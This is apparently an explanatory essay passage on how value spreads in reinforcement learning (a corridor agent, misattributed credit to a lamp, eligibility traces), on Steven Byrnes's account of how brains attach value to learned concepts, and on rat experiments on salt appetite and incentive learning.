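We now add a lamp to the corridor wall. It is either red or green and changes colour at every step. Its starting colour is random in each episode, and the lamp doesn't affect the agent's movements or the reward. Once the agent has seen the lamp, it can predict every later colour in the episode. A full description of the situation now includes the place and the colour, so there are eight combinations before $s_5$.

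Training a model only to predict pushes it to learn about the lamp. The agent's position is always predictable, so a model that ignored the lamp would make all its errors on the lamp's next colour, which it would guess wrongly half the time.

In the backward sweep, by contrast, the lamp's colour doesn't affect the value of any state. The agent gets the reward from $s_4$ whatever the colour, so $s_4$ is worth 1 with a red or green lamp. When the agent moves from $s_3$ to $s_4$, the lamp changes colour, but both versions of $s_4$ are worth 1, so both versions of $s_3$ are worth 0.9. The colour makes no difference at earlier steps for the same reason. An agent that raises its accuracy on the lamp from 50% to 100% therefore keeps the same values, as would an agent whose model had the colours reversed.

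Lehnert and Littman give the example of a self-driving car that must detect the brake lights of the car in front but can ignore that car's colour. An agent can save effort by merging situations that differ only in irrelevant details. In one of their examples, a grid of nine squares shrinks to three states because only the column affects the reward. In the corridor, ignoring the lamp would reduce the eight combinations to four. The game-playing program MuZero learns a model that need not include the lamp at all.

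Keeping the lamp in the model can still be useful. Suppose the reward rule changes, and entering $s_5$ now gives the reward only if the lamp was green in $s_4$. Since the colours alternate, an episode that starts with red will end in reward and one that starts with green will not. An agent with the lamp in its model can sweep backwards again and find that $s_1$ has a value of 0.729 with a red lamp and 0 with a green one. Its predictions about the lamp are the same as before, but the value of the starting state now depends on them. An agent that had merged the colours would have to learn about the lamp from scratch.

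### A lamp that takes some of the credit

The first lamp did no harm because the agent saw both colours in every place. Replace it with a lamp that stays off until the agent reaches $s_4$ and then lights up. This lamp doesn't affect anything either. But suppose the agent no longer keeps a separate value for every situation, which it couldn't do in a large world. It describes each state by a list of features $x_i$, gives each feature a weight $w_i$, and adds up the weights of the features present:

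$$V(s)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i(s), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\delta\,x_i(s)$$

Here $\delta$ is the TD error. Sutton used this form for his main results. Because each weight changes in proportion to $x_i$, every feature that is present gets a share of the credit, even if it had nothing to do with the reward.

Two features are present in $s_4$, the place and the lit lamp. When the first reward arrives, the error is 1 and each weight rises by 0.5. Together the weights give $s_4$ its correct value of 1, so the error there disappears and learning stops, with half the credit assigned to the lamp. If the lamp had a stronger signal, with a feature value of 2 while the place had a value of 1, an agent learning in small steps would end up assigning the lamp four-fifths of the credit.

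As long as the lamp lights only in $s_4$, all the agent's predictions can be right, and more walking won't expose the mistake. But if someone lights the lamp in $s_1$, the agent values that state at 0.729 + 0.5 = 1.229, which is more than it gives $s_4$, the state next to the reward. If the bulb fails, the agent values $s_4$ at only 0.5, even though the reward is still one step away.

A faulty bulb would help the agent learn. Suppose the lamp fails on every second trip. On a dark trip, the reward is larger than the agent expected, and the whole correction goes to the place's weight. On the next lit trip, the agent expects too much, and both weights come down. The lamp's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.375 after one pair of trips and to 0.281 after two. It keeps losing a quarter of its value with each pair, while the place's weight climbs towards 1.

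Giving value to something that accompanies a reward is sometimes correct. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The TD error raises the value of the sound, which is reasonable because hearing it gives the mouse new information. The mouse would be mistaken if it found a way to make the sound and expected cheese to follow. TD learning can't distinguish these cases, because it tracks what tends to come before a reward and not what produces it. A model can, but only if the agent has seen what happens when the sound or the lamp occurs on its own.

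### Long corridors, false shortcuts and closed doors

In a corridor with 100 steps to the reward, plain TD learning would take 100 episodes to change the value of the starting state. The correct value of that state would be only about 0.00003 with a discount of 0.9, but 0.37 with a discount of 0.99. Designers can speed up the spread with an *eligibility trace*, a record of the states the agent has recently visited. Each TD error then updates every state in the record, and a state's share of the update shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first walk down the five-state corridor would give all four states half their correct values.

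The drawback of longer traces is that they also pass back more of the luck in each outcome. Sutton tested this on a row of seven states, where a walker starts in the middle and moves left or right at random until it reaches an end. After seeing ten walks once each, the learner had to estimate the chance of finishing at the right-hand end. It did worst with $\lambda = 1$ and best with $\lambda$ at about 0.3. In the five-state corridor, where there is no luck, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 would give $s_1$ only about 0.01 from the first walk.

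A model avoids the delay, but the agent then depends on the model being right. If the model wrongly records that $s_2$ leads straight to $s_4$, a backward sweep sets the value of $s_2$ to 0.9 and $s_1$ to 0.81, and a more efficient sweep spreads the mistake sooner. Errors also build up when an agent imagines a long sequence of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right. *Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting imagined sequences from states the agent has visited, and describes methods that keep them short. Real steps also reveal the model's mistake, because the next time the agent leaves $s_2$ it will arrive in $s_3$.

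No sweep can reach a state that is missing from the model. Suppose the wall at $s_2$ has a door that the agent has never opened, with a reward of 10 behind it. The value of $s_2$ stays at 0.81, because Dyna and prioritized sweeping both work from transitions the agent has recorded. Before the agent finds its first reward, every value is 0 and there is nothing to spread. Moore and Atkeson addressed this with what they call "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which steers the agent towards places it knows little about. That may well get it through the door, but the value that draws it there comes from the designer's assumption, not from a reward the agent has received.

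An agent that works with features can guess the value of a room it has never entered, because the room may contain things it has met before. If the room has a lit lamp, the agent that gave half its credit to the lamp will value the room at 0.5.

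## A slice of cake: how a brain might attach value to learned concepts

In the corridor, the designer wrote both the list of features, such as the place and the lamp, and the reward rule. But an animal has to learn most of its features from experience. Its rewards seem to come from circuits that evolution shaped long before the animal formed any concepts, so something has to connect those circuits to the concepts it learns.

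In a 2022 series of posts, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed how the brain might attach value to learned concepts. He revised much of the series in January 2026. He presents the account as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

### Two parts of a brain

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into parts that must learn before they are useful and parts that don't. The first group, which he calls the *Learning Subsystem*, makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its learning rules and large-scale wiring are built in, but its first outputs are random and don't help the animal. It gradually builds the animal's world model.

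The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which work from birth and follow rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". They also send rewards and corrections to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, even though the learning parts of their brains work in similar ways.

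Each subsystem processes the senses in its own way. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird of prey. The genome can't connect the running-away circuit to the right neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will encode the expanding shape. The mouse therefore needs a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, with wiring that the genome can specify.

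Byrnes proposes that *Thought Assessors* connect the two subsystems. These are perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for salivating or crying. Their input is whatever is active in the world model, so a thought alone can activate them. In Byrnes's example, the neurons that encode kittens shivering in the rain help a person recognise such a scene. She can also use these neurons to make herself cry, because a Thought Assessor has learned that their activity tends to come before crying.

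One Thought Assessor estimates *valence*, the brain's overall judgement of whether the current thought is good or bad. A thought with positive valence persists and can start to control behaviour, while one with negative valence is replaced by another. The Steering Subsystem either uses the estimate or overrides it, for example when the animal is in pain. Valence therefore mixes the reward received with the value the brain has learned to expect, which the corridor agent kept separate.

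### The first bite

Byrnes's main example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he had eaten once, two years earlier. Long before he tasted it, his cortex had built a world model by predicting what he would see, hear and feel. This learning needs no reward, since what happens next shows whether a prediction was right. Rewards can still affect it indirectly by making a person want to learn about one subject rather than another. The model let him think about cakes, forks and himself eating, but the thought of eating this cake did not yet appeal to him strongly.

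When he took the first bite, his taste buds sent a signal to the taste area of his cortex and to his brainstem. Hardwired circuits in the brainstem combined the taste and texture with the state of his body. They made him salivate, released hormones and changed his heart rate. His Thought Assessors had predicted only a mild reaction. He would have said beforehand that the cake would be delicious, but Thought Assessors learn from the hardwired reactions, not from what a person would say.

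The Steering Subsystem then sent corrections, and the Thought Assessors adjusted to predict a stronger reaction the next time he was about to eat the cake. From then on, the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" led them to predict salivation, hormones and positive valence.

Such a correction could also give value to things that had nothing to do with the taste, as happened with the lamp in the corridor. If the cake came on a blue plate, the plate might gain some value and keep it until Byrnes ate something dull from a blue plate.

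When he took the bite, the difference between the taste he expected and the taste he got improved his world model, which now included the taste of the cake. The cake also became important to him because of his brainstem's reaction. On this account, someone whose brainstem didn't respond to sweet food could learn exactly what the cake tastes like without wanting a second slice.

### From an idle thought to the bakery

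Most of the Thought Assessors matter only in the last seconds before a bite. Byrnes thinks longer plans depend mostly on valence, partly because of experiments on salt-deprived rats. Thoughts that are far from eating, such as phoning a bakery, have to get their value from the cake.

Byrnes describes a series of thoughts that seem more and more "real", from idle musing about the cake, through a possible plan and a decision to carry it out, to a forkful on its way to the mouth. Less real thoughts often come just before more real ones, and the most real thoughts come just before the cake itself, so temporal-difference learning can pass value back along the series. In the corridor example this took many walks, but Byrnes thinks the brain learns early in life that plans tend to lead to their goals, so once the cake seems good, musing about it and planning for it seem good too.

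Valence rises whenever Byrnes moves from musing to a plan, so the plan tends to persist. If he slips back into musing, valence falls and another thought can replace it. People often compare options by thinking of them one after another. For example, someone might decide to go to the gym and then think of going to a café instead. On Byrnes's account, the second thought stays if its valence is higher, and otherwise the first one returns.

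The body's current state can affect a thought's valence. Suppose Byrnes feels sick while calling to order a cake for next week. A Thought Assessor predicts that the call will lead to eating, and his hardwired circuits respond to that prediction and to the nausea by lowering the valence of the call. Ordering the cake feels unpleasant, even though he knows he will enjoy it next week. He may order it anyway, because the valence estimate is still high enough or because he thinks of himself as someone who plans sensibly, a separate thought with its own valence.

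An earlier version of the account tied the realness of a thought more closely to how strongly it activates the concept of eating the cake. Eli Tyre, a reader, objected that vividly imagining the cake would activate this concept much more than looking at a map for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk to bake one. But finding the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. If strong activation were enough, people would daydream about cake and never shop for the ingredients.

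Byrnes replied that the cortex must have some signals that distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell the two apart. The Thought Assessors would learn that these signals help predict good outcomes. Daydreams would keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans and can be enjoyable. Suppose eating the cake is worth 10, a workable plan succeeds eight times in ten, and a daydream turns into such a plan one time in ten. If we ignore delay, the plan is worth 8 and the daydream 0.8, so the plan is worth more unless the pleasure of daydreaming adds more than 7.2.

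In January 2026 Byrnes rewrote this part, thanked Tyre and called the earlier version dubious. He now takes no position on what realness is in the brain, though he still thinks strength of activation is probably part of it. The new version explains why people both plan and fantasise, but it is harder to test, because until someone finds the signals that distinguish a plan from a fantasy, it could fit both a person who shops for the cake and one who only dreams about it.

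Another reader asked why people stick to a plan instead of drifting to an unrelated pleasant thought, such as lying under a weighted blanket. Byrnes answered that the pleasure comes mostly from getting under the blanket and soon fades, so the thought of staying there has little valence.

### Rita and the genome

Cake is an easy case because the brainstem can taste it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes considers an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies she thinks he is stupid. He expects this to trigger an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He thinks the drive is innate partly because children want admiration from a very young age, when it often brings them no obvious benefit. He would also be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more.

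The remark can hurt only if a hardwired circuit responds to the pattern of cortical activity that represents Rita and what she implied. Byrnes learned everything in that pattern during his lifetime, including who Rita is and how people hint at things. The genome can't specify a connection to the neurons involved because it can't specify which neurons they will be. Learning can't make the connection on its own either, because it needs a signal that shows afterwards whether there was an insult. No sense organ provides that signal for insults, as the tongue does for cake.

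Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, but it differs from Harnad's. Harnad asked how symbols inside a system could be connected to the things they stand for. Byrnes's concept of Rita already has that connection, since he knows who she is and what she meant. It still needs a connection to his innate reactions. The genome's problem is therefore mainly about relevance, and a rough solution would be enough if it usually triggered the right reaction.

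### Goslings and strangers

Byrnes tries out possible solutions on simpler behaviour, starting with *filial imprinting*. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object it sees. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes.

He suggests that one Thought Assessor is reserved for the mother. During the critical hours, whenever a simple visual system in the brainstem detects anything roughly like a mother goose, it sends a correction that trains the Thought Assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. After the critical hours, the corrections stop permanently. The Thought Assessor now responds to a particular object that the genome could not have described, but its output goes to a fixed place in the Steering Subsystem. Hardwired circuits there can reward the gosling for staying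 close to the object and for planning to approach it.

This explains how a learned appearance could come to matter, but it doesn't settle what the signal represents. When a gosling follows a box, its Thought Assessor may be representing the box correctly or misrepresenting it as a mother, since the gosling would follow the box in either case.

A reader pointed out that the Thought Assessor might stop working as the gosling learns more, because the neurons it depends on could come to represent other things. It would also miss what the gosling later learns about its mother, such as her smell. Byrnes wasn't sure this was a problem, but doubted it could be fixed directly, since after the critical hours there is no independent signal of which goose is the mother. The Thought Assessor could keep training itself on cases where it was already confident, but it might then drift until it responded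 to random patterns. He suggested that an older goose might switch to another mechanism, such as wanting to be near familiar geese, though he said he knew very little about geese.

His second sketch explains why some small children are afraid of strangers. The brainstem detects an adult from simple cues and reacts with fear by default. After a frightening first meeting, the child's Thought Assessors predict fear when she sees the same person again. If the stranger stays and plays with her, nothing bad happens and a new toy makes her relax. Her Thought Assessors then learn to predict that she is safe with this person, and that prediction overrides the default fear the next time they meet. The hardwired cue only has to detect adults in general, because the child learns how to respond to each individual.

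An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes another way to get from a simple cue to a complicated concept. In a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an infant starts with a built-in ability to notice when one object makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the infant can use these events to learn what hands look like. It can then learn to judge where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands. Each concept provides the training signal for the next, so the genome needs to specify only the first cue and a way of detecting faces.

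### Someone else's stomach

Rita's remark matters because of what it shows about her thoughts, so the examples of the goslings and the strangers don't explain it. For cases like this, Byrnes proposes a *transient empathetic simulation*, a brief, involuntary echo of what another person seems to be feeling.

Suppose a woman's Thought Assessor has learned to predict a cringe when she is punched in the stomach. The concept "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neurons with "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get punched should produce a weaker version of the same signal. The signal goes to the Steering Subsystem, which can't interpret the concepts but can use the predicted cringe. Hardwired circuits can then respond to the other person's feeling, taking into account her own state and how much she likes him.

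Rita's remark could work similarly. Byrnes would briefly echo her low opinion of him, and a hardwired circuit would respond to the echo by making the thought unpleasant. The effect would be stronger if he admired her. Byrnes regards this drive as his most promising case, but says he still has work to do on it.

He distinguishes these echoes from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer, is often voluntary and leads people to help. An echo can produce kindness or cruelty. For example, someone may feel pleased when a rival is unhappy. He once used envy as his opening example, but now suspects it isn't specifically social. A child who sees another child with a juice box may be frustrated only because it reminds her of juice she can't have, and an empty shelf in a shop could frustrate her in the same way.

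Byrnes points out a difficulty with this mechanism. When someone watches another person get punched, her own stomach is fine, so her cringe is a false alarm. Normal corrections would teach the Thought Assessor to respond only to her own stomach, just as the faulty bulb gradually reduced the lamp's value. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem withholds the correction when a feeling belongs to someone else. The Steering Subsystem would then need to recognise such cases, so he proposes another Thought Assessor that learns to respond when a person is paying attention to another human.

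Byrnes's evidence for the echoes is mostly indirect. He notices that he feels proudest of something at the moment he imagines a friend being impressed by it. He also argues that the echoes would arise automatically if the rest of his model is right, and says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts within it. Both of these arguments assume the model, so they don't support the echoes for anyone who doubts it. A reader also pointed out that showing people have these involuntary echoes takes different evidence from showing that the echoes come from overlap between concepts of oneself and of others.

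Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that how social instincts work had puzzled him since 2019. The preprint version (2026), last updated in May, gives a fuller sketch, adding ideas about learning in the amygdala and about brainstem signals that direct attention and change how fast other parts of the brain learn. Slowing learning at the right moments might be one way to stop corrections from erasing the echoes.

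### What the cortex has at birth

The genome's problem depends on how much the cortex has to learn. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), Byrnes argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start with no useful content. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which found that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year or more. He also argues that all parts of the cortex use much the same learning method, which would be hard to explain if each came with its own built-in knowledge.

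Another argument comes from *granule cells*, neurons that combine incoming signals in many ways. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each one's connections. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar part of their brains. If the details of these connections are random, neurons further along can use the signals only by learning what they mean. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from how well his assumptions have explained other facts about the brain, which is difficult for anyone else to check.

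A reader who knew the neuroscience disagreed that the cortex learns from scratch. He wrote that connections between its layers aren't random, and that animals that have never been able to see still have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of activity that pass across the retina before the eyes open. Such learning could explain the neurons, but it makes Byrnes's hypothesis harder to test, because a useful connection in a newborn animal might be either innate or learned. The reader accepted that a system that learned from scratch could end up working much like the brain, but he thought evolution had given the cortex some useful structure to begin with.

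Byrnes says neuroscientists rarely ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, as a supporter of the idea that the cortex does. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to disagree strongly, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. If they are right and the cortex has some concepts built in, the genome could connect some social reactions to those concepts directly. Connecting reactions to Rita would still require another mechanism, since no one is born with a concept of her.

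The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details". Its writer had argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, and so already favoured this kind of idea. The essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions contain many separate hardwired circuits. It also describes fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre.

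Songbirds provide closer evidence about how a brain might use something it has learned to produce its own rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The reward therefore depends on both a learned song and whether the bird is singing to a potential mate. This fits Byrnes's model, though it doesn't show that people have Thought Assessors for cake or for insults. According to the essay, testing the details would probably require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

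## Rats whose bodily needs change: tests of how value is attached

An experimenter can change a rat's needs overnight, then test how the rat now values things it has already learned about. This is much quicker than mapping a brain, and it tests some of the same ideas. An older experiment changed what rats found in a maze but not what they needed.

### Ten days in a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported on hungry rats that ran through a maze once a day. The maze had 14 junctions, each with one way forward and one dead end. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and the rest found it only from the eleventh day on.

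The rats that always found food made steadily fewer wrong turns, while those that never found any improved only a little. The late-fed rats did no better than the unfed ones until day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start. They must have learned much of the layout, including where the dead ends were, before they had much reason to avoid them. Psychologists call learning that doesn't yet show in behavior *latent learning*.

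Plain temporal-difference learning would have been too slow to produce this result, since food at the end of this maze would have taken about 14 runs to affect the value of the first junction. A long eligibility trace could pass the reward back in one run, but it would also give credit to the wrong turns on that run. A rat with a model of the maze could work backwards from the food. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) counts latent learning among the signs that animals plan with a model.

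These rats already knew that food was good to eat when they were hungry. A harder test is whether a rat will seek out something it has only ever found disgusting, once its body needs it.

### A lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers. One lever came out of the cage wall with a sound just before a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A different lever came out before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids came regardless of what the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

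After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this need was new to them. The next day the levers came out again but no liquid followed, so the rats had no chance to discover that they now liked the taste.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. The rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't simply made them want to chew any lever.

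The researchers also watched the rats' faces in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape when they don't. More than 80% of the rats showed signs of liking while the salt lever was out, before they had tasted any salt that day. When the salt water came, these signs were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive.

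Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less. This result is harder to interpret because, although the rats hadn't tasted the very salty water again, they had been drinking a weaker solution as their need for salt faded.

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Fos rose most when rats that needed salt saw the lever, increasing by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps turn rewards into action. It rose less in rats that needed salt but didn't see the lever. The 21 rats were split among four conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

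The lever predicted the same salty taste throughout, and only the rats' need changed. If the rats had stored only that the lever was bad, they would have stayed away until they tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats used a memory of the taste itself, separate from how unpleasant it had been. The successor representation similarly separates visits from rewards. But the rats also needed a new reward for saltiness, and they couldn't have learned it from experience, because every salty squirt had been disgusting.

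Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore count this as a kind of model-based learning. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that one thing predicts another, as the lever predicts salt, whatever the animal does. Cues for food can also lose value without new experience. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that after rats had eaten until they were full, food cues triggered less release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, even though the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together again.

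### Thirsty rats that ignore sugar water

Rats can do surprisingly badly on a test that looks easier. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described the classic version in a 2002 review. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them something to drink.

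Other rats were given pellets and sugar water in earlier sessions, without any lever or chain. Those that were thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that were hungry showed no preference. Drinking sugar water while thirsty was enough to produce the preference, but drinking plain water while thirsty was not. The rats seemed to need experience of that particular drink in that particular state. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*.

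Rats also require such experience when a bodily need weakens. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) trained very thirsty rats to work for a sweet or starchy drink and tested them when they were less thirsty. The rats worked less only if they had already drunk it in the less thirsty state. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report the same for hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats trained to press a lever for pellets while hungry pressed just as much when less hungry, unless they had eaten the pellets in that state before.

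In one exception, rats that trained while thirsty and then became hungry favoured an action that had given them sugar water over one that had given them salt water, without any special experience. The experimenters attributed this to an asymmetry between the effects of hunger and thirst. Thirsty rats tend to eat less, so these rats may already have drunk the sugar water while somewhat hungry. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Rescorla also used experiments in which a food became associated with illness to question whether rats always need incentive learning.

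Another exception appears in Balleine's first study of incentive learning, from 1992. After pressing a lever, rats had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but didn't push open the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed the lever slowly but pushed open the flap often. Their use of the flap depended on their current hunger, while their lever pressing depended on their hunger during training.

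Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) explained the difference with two processes. In the first, the body's state directly affects how an animal responds to cues, even if the animal has never had the food or drink in that state. In the second, deliberate actions depend on how much the animal values the outcome, and it has to learn that value separately for each state. This account fits both the salt lever and the sugar-water lever. It can also explain the flap if rats approach it as a cue for food, much as they approached the sugar lever.

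But this explanation doesn't account for how the cue gets its new value. Researchers who study cues have tried to describe how a bodily need could provide it.

### Changing the value when the cue appears

Berridge and his colleagues call the pull of a cue its *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks. They distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward, because one can occur without the other. A person addicted to a drug may feel a strong pull towards it without expecting to enjoy it.

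Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, start with a stored value of the kind that temporal-difference learning produces. They let the body's state change it at the moment the animal meets the cue:

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde r(r_t,\kappa)=\kappa\, r_t \quad\text{or}\quad r_t+\ln\kappa$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the cue's incentive salience, $r_t$ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the stored value of the next state. The factor $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the animal's present need. If the need is the same as in training, $\kappa$ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary stored value.

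Multiplying by a positive $\kappa$ can make a reward more or less attractive but can't make a bad one good. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3, nothing of value comes later, and $\kappa$ rises to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, so the rat would avoid the lever more strongly. Adding $\ln 5$ (about 1.6) gives 0.3, so the rat would approach the lever. A negative multiplier would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the best. Adding the same amount to each preserves their order, which Zhang and colleagues think is more realistic.

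Each need has its own $\kappa$, so a shortage of salt can raise the value of the salt lever without affecting that of the sugar lever. The model was partly meant to explain earlier recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Neurons there had fired strongly in response to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted very salty water. When the rats needed salt for the first time, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in that state.

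The equation describes the reversal but doesn't really predict it. It doesn't specify how large $\kappa$ should be for a given shortage of salt, and the researchers add instead of multiplying because they already know the value changes sign. They also intend the equation only for cues and attribute habits and deliberate expectations to other processes, so it doesn't explain why thirsty rats neglected the sugar-water lever.

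The equation might help explain the flap result, however. In it, $\kappa$ changes the immediate reward but not the stored value of later states, so a need should have its greatest effect just before the reward. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in rats that met two cues in a row before receiving sugar. Amphetamine mainly strengthened the brain's response to the later cue.

### Reward as distance from a set point

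*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* derives the reward from the state of the body. The body has a set point, such as its ideal level of sodium, and a *drive* that grows with the distance from it. A food or drink is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, apply this to salt. If $H$ is the current level, $D$ is the drive and $\hat K$ is how much the animal expects the drink to add, the reward is

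$$r = D(H)-D(H+\hat K)$$

Suppose the set point is 10, the drive is the square of the distance from it, and a drink adds 2. The reward then depends on the level before the drink:

| Sodium before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same salty drink is good for an animal that lacks salt and bad for one that has enough. The theory therefore predicts when the drink's value should change sign, whereas Zhang and colleagues have to choose a $\kappa$ that produces the change.

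Psychologists once explained motivation in terms of drives, and reward as the reduction of a drive. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, says that explanations based on attractive incentives have largely replaced this account. One problem with drive reduction is that food injected straight into a vein isn't rewarding, even though it reduces the drive as much as food an animal eats. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) deals with this by calculating reward from the animal's estimate, based on taste, of what the food will do for its body. The animal therefore gets the reward without waiting for digestion.

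Duriez and colleagues give the estimate $\hat K$ an innate starting value, which the animal then corrects by experience. Rats that lack sodium and have never had lithium chloride drink it as readily as ordinary salt because it activates the same taste fibres, but it doesn't supply the sodium they need. The taste therefore matters to these rats even when they wrongly estimate what it will do for them.

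An innate starting value could also make the salt lever newly appealing, but only if the rat uses the lever to predict the taste and then works out the reward from its current sodium level. The simulated rats of Duriez and colleagues store a value for each action and update it after drinking. If they stored a value for the lever in the same way, that value would stay negative until they tasted the salt.

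Lever pressing fits a stored value better than a recalculated one. A rat that has eaten pellets while hungry knows what they do for hunger, so if it recalculated their reward, it would press less as soon as it was full. Dickinson and his colleagues found no such immediate drop. The results for thirst have another possible explanation, because a rat that has only drunk sugar water while hungry may not know how well it relieves thirst. Homeostatic theory can fit these results if the rat recalculates the value of cues and stores the value of earlier actions, but it doesn't explain why the rat would treat the two differently.

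*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain stores a separate prediction for each kind of reward, such as salt or food, and weights these predictions by the body's current needs. If so, a rat could re-value the salt lever at once. A full rat should also stop pressing the food lever at once, unless something prevents the new weights from affecting that action.

Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, instead let need affect learning itself. They approximate the usefulness of a reward as its size multiplied by the animal's need, and the speed of learning is proportional to the square of that need. In their simulations, the need is 0.2 when sodium is nearly balanced and 2 when it is depleted, so learning is 100 times slower in the balanced state and an animal trained in that state learns almost nothing about the cue.

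They designed this model to match an experiment by Cone and colleagues, whose rats learned about a salt cue while their sodium was balanced. When the rats later lacked sodium, their dopamine rose in response to the salt but not the cue. This is hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's rats, which approached the cue at once. The difference may lie in what the researchers measured, because dopamine release and attraction to a cue need not occur together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt, though that experiment didn't test their response to cues.

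### Byrnes's two pathways

Byrnes compares the two kinds of experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. He thinks the distinction between cues and actions, which matters a great deal to experimenters, may not matter to rats. His explanation depends on the Thought Assessors, the small predictors that connect the brain's learned model to its hardwired circuits. A change in bodily state can alter behaviour through them in two ways.

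One pathway is learned. When a rat drinks sugar water while thirsty, it finds the drink good, and its valence predictor learns to value the combination of thirst and sugar water. Later, when the rat is thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar water, the same combination is present, so the thought seems good. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty has not learned to value the combination.

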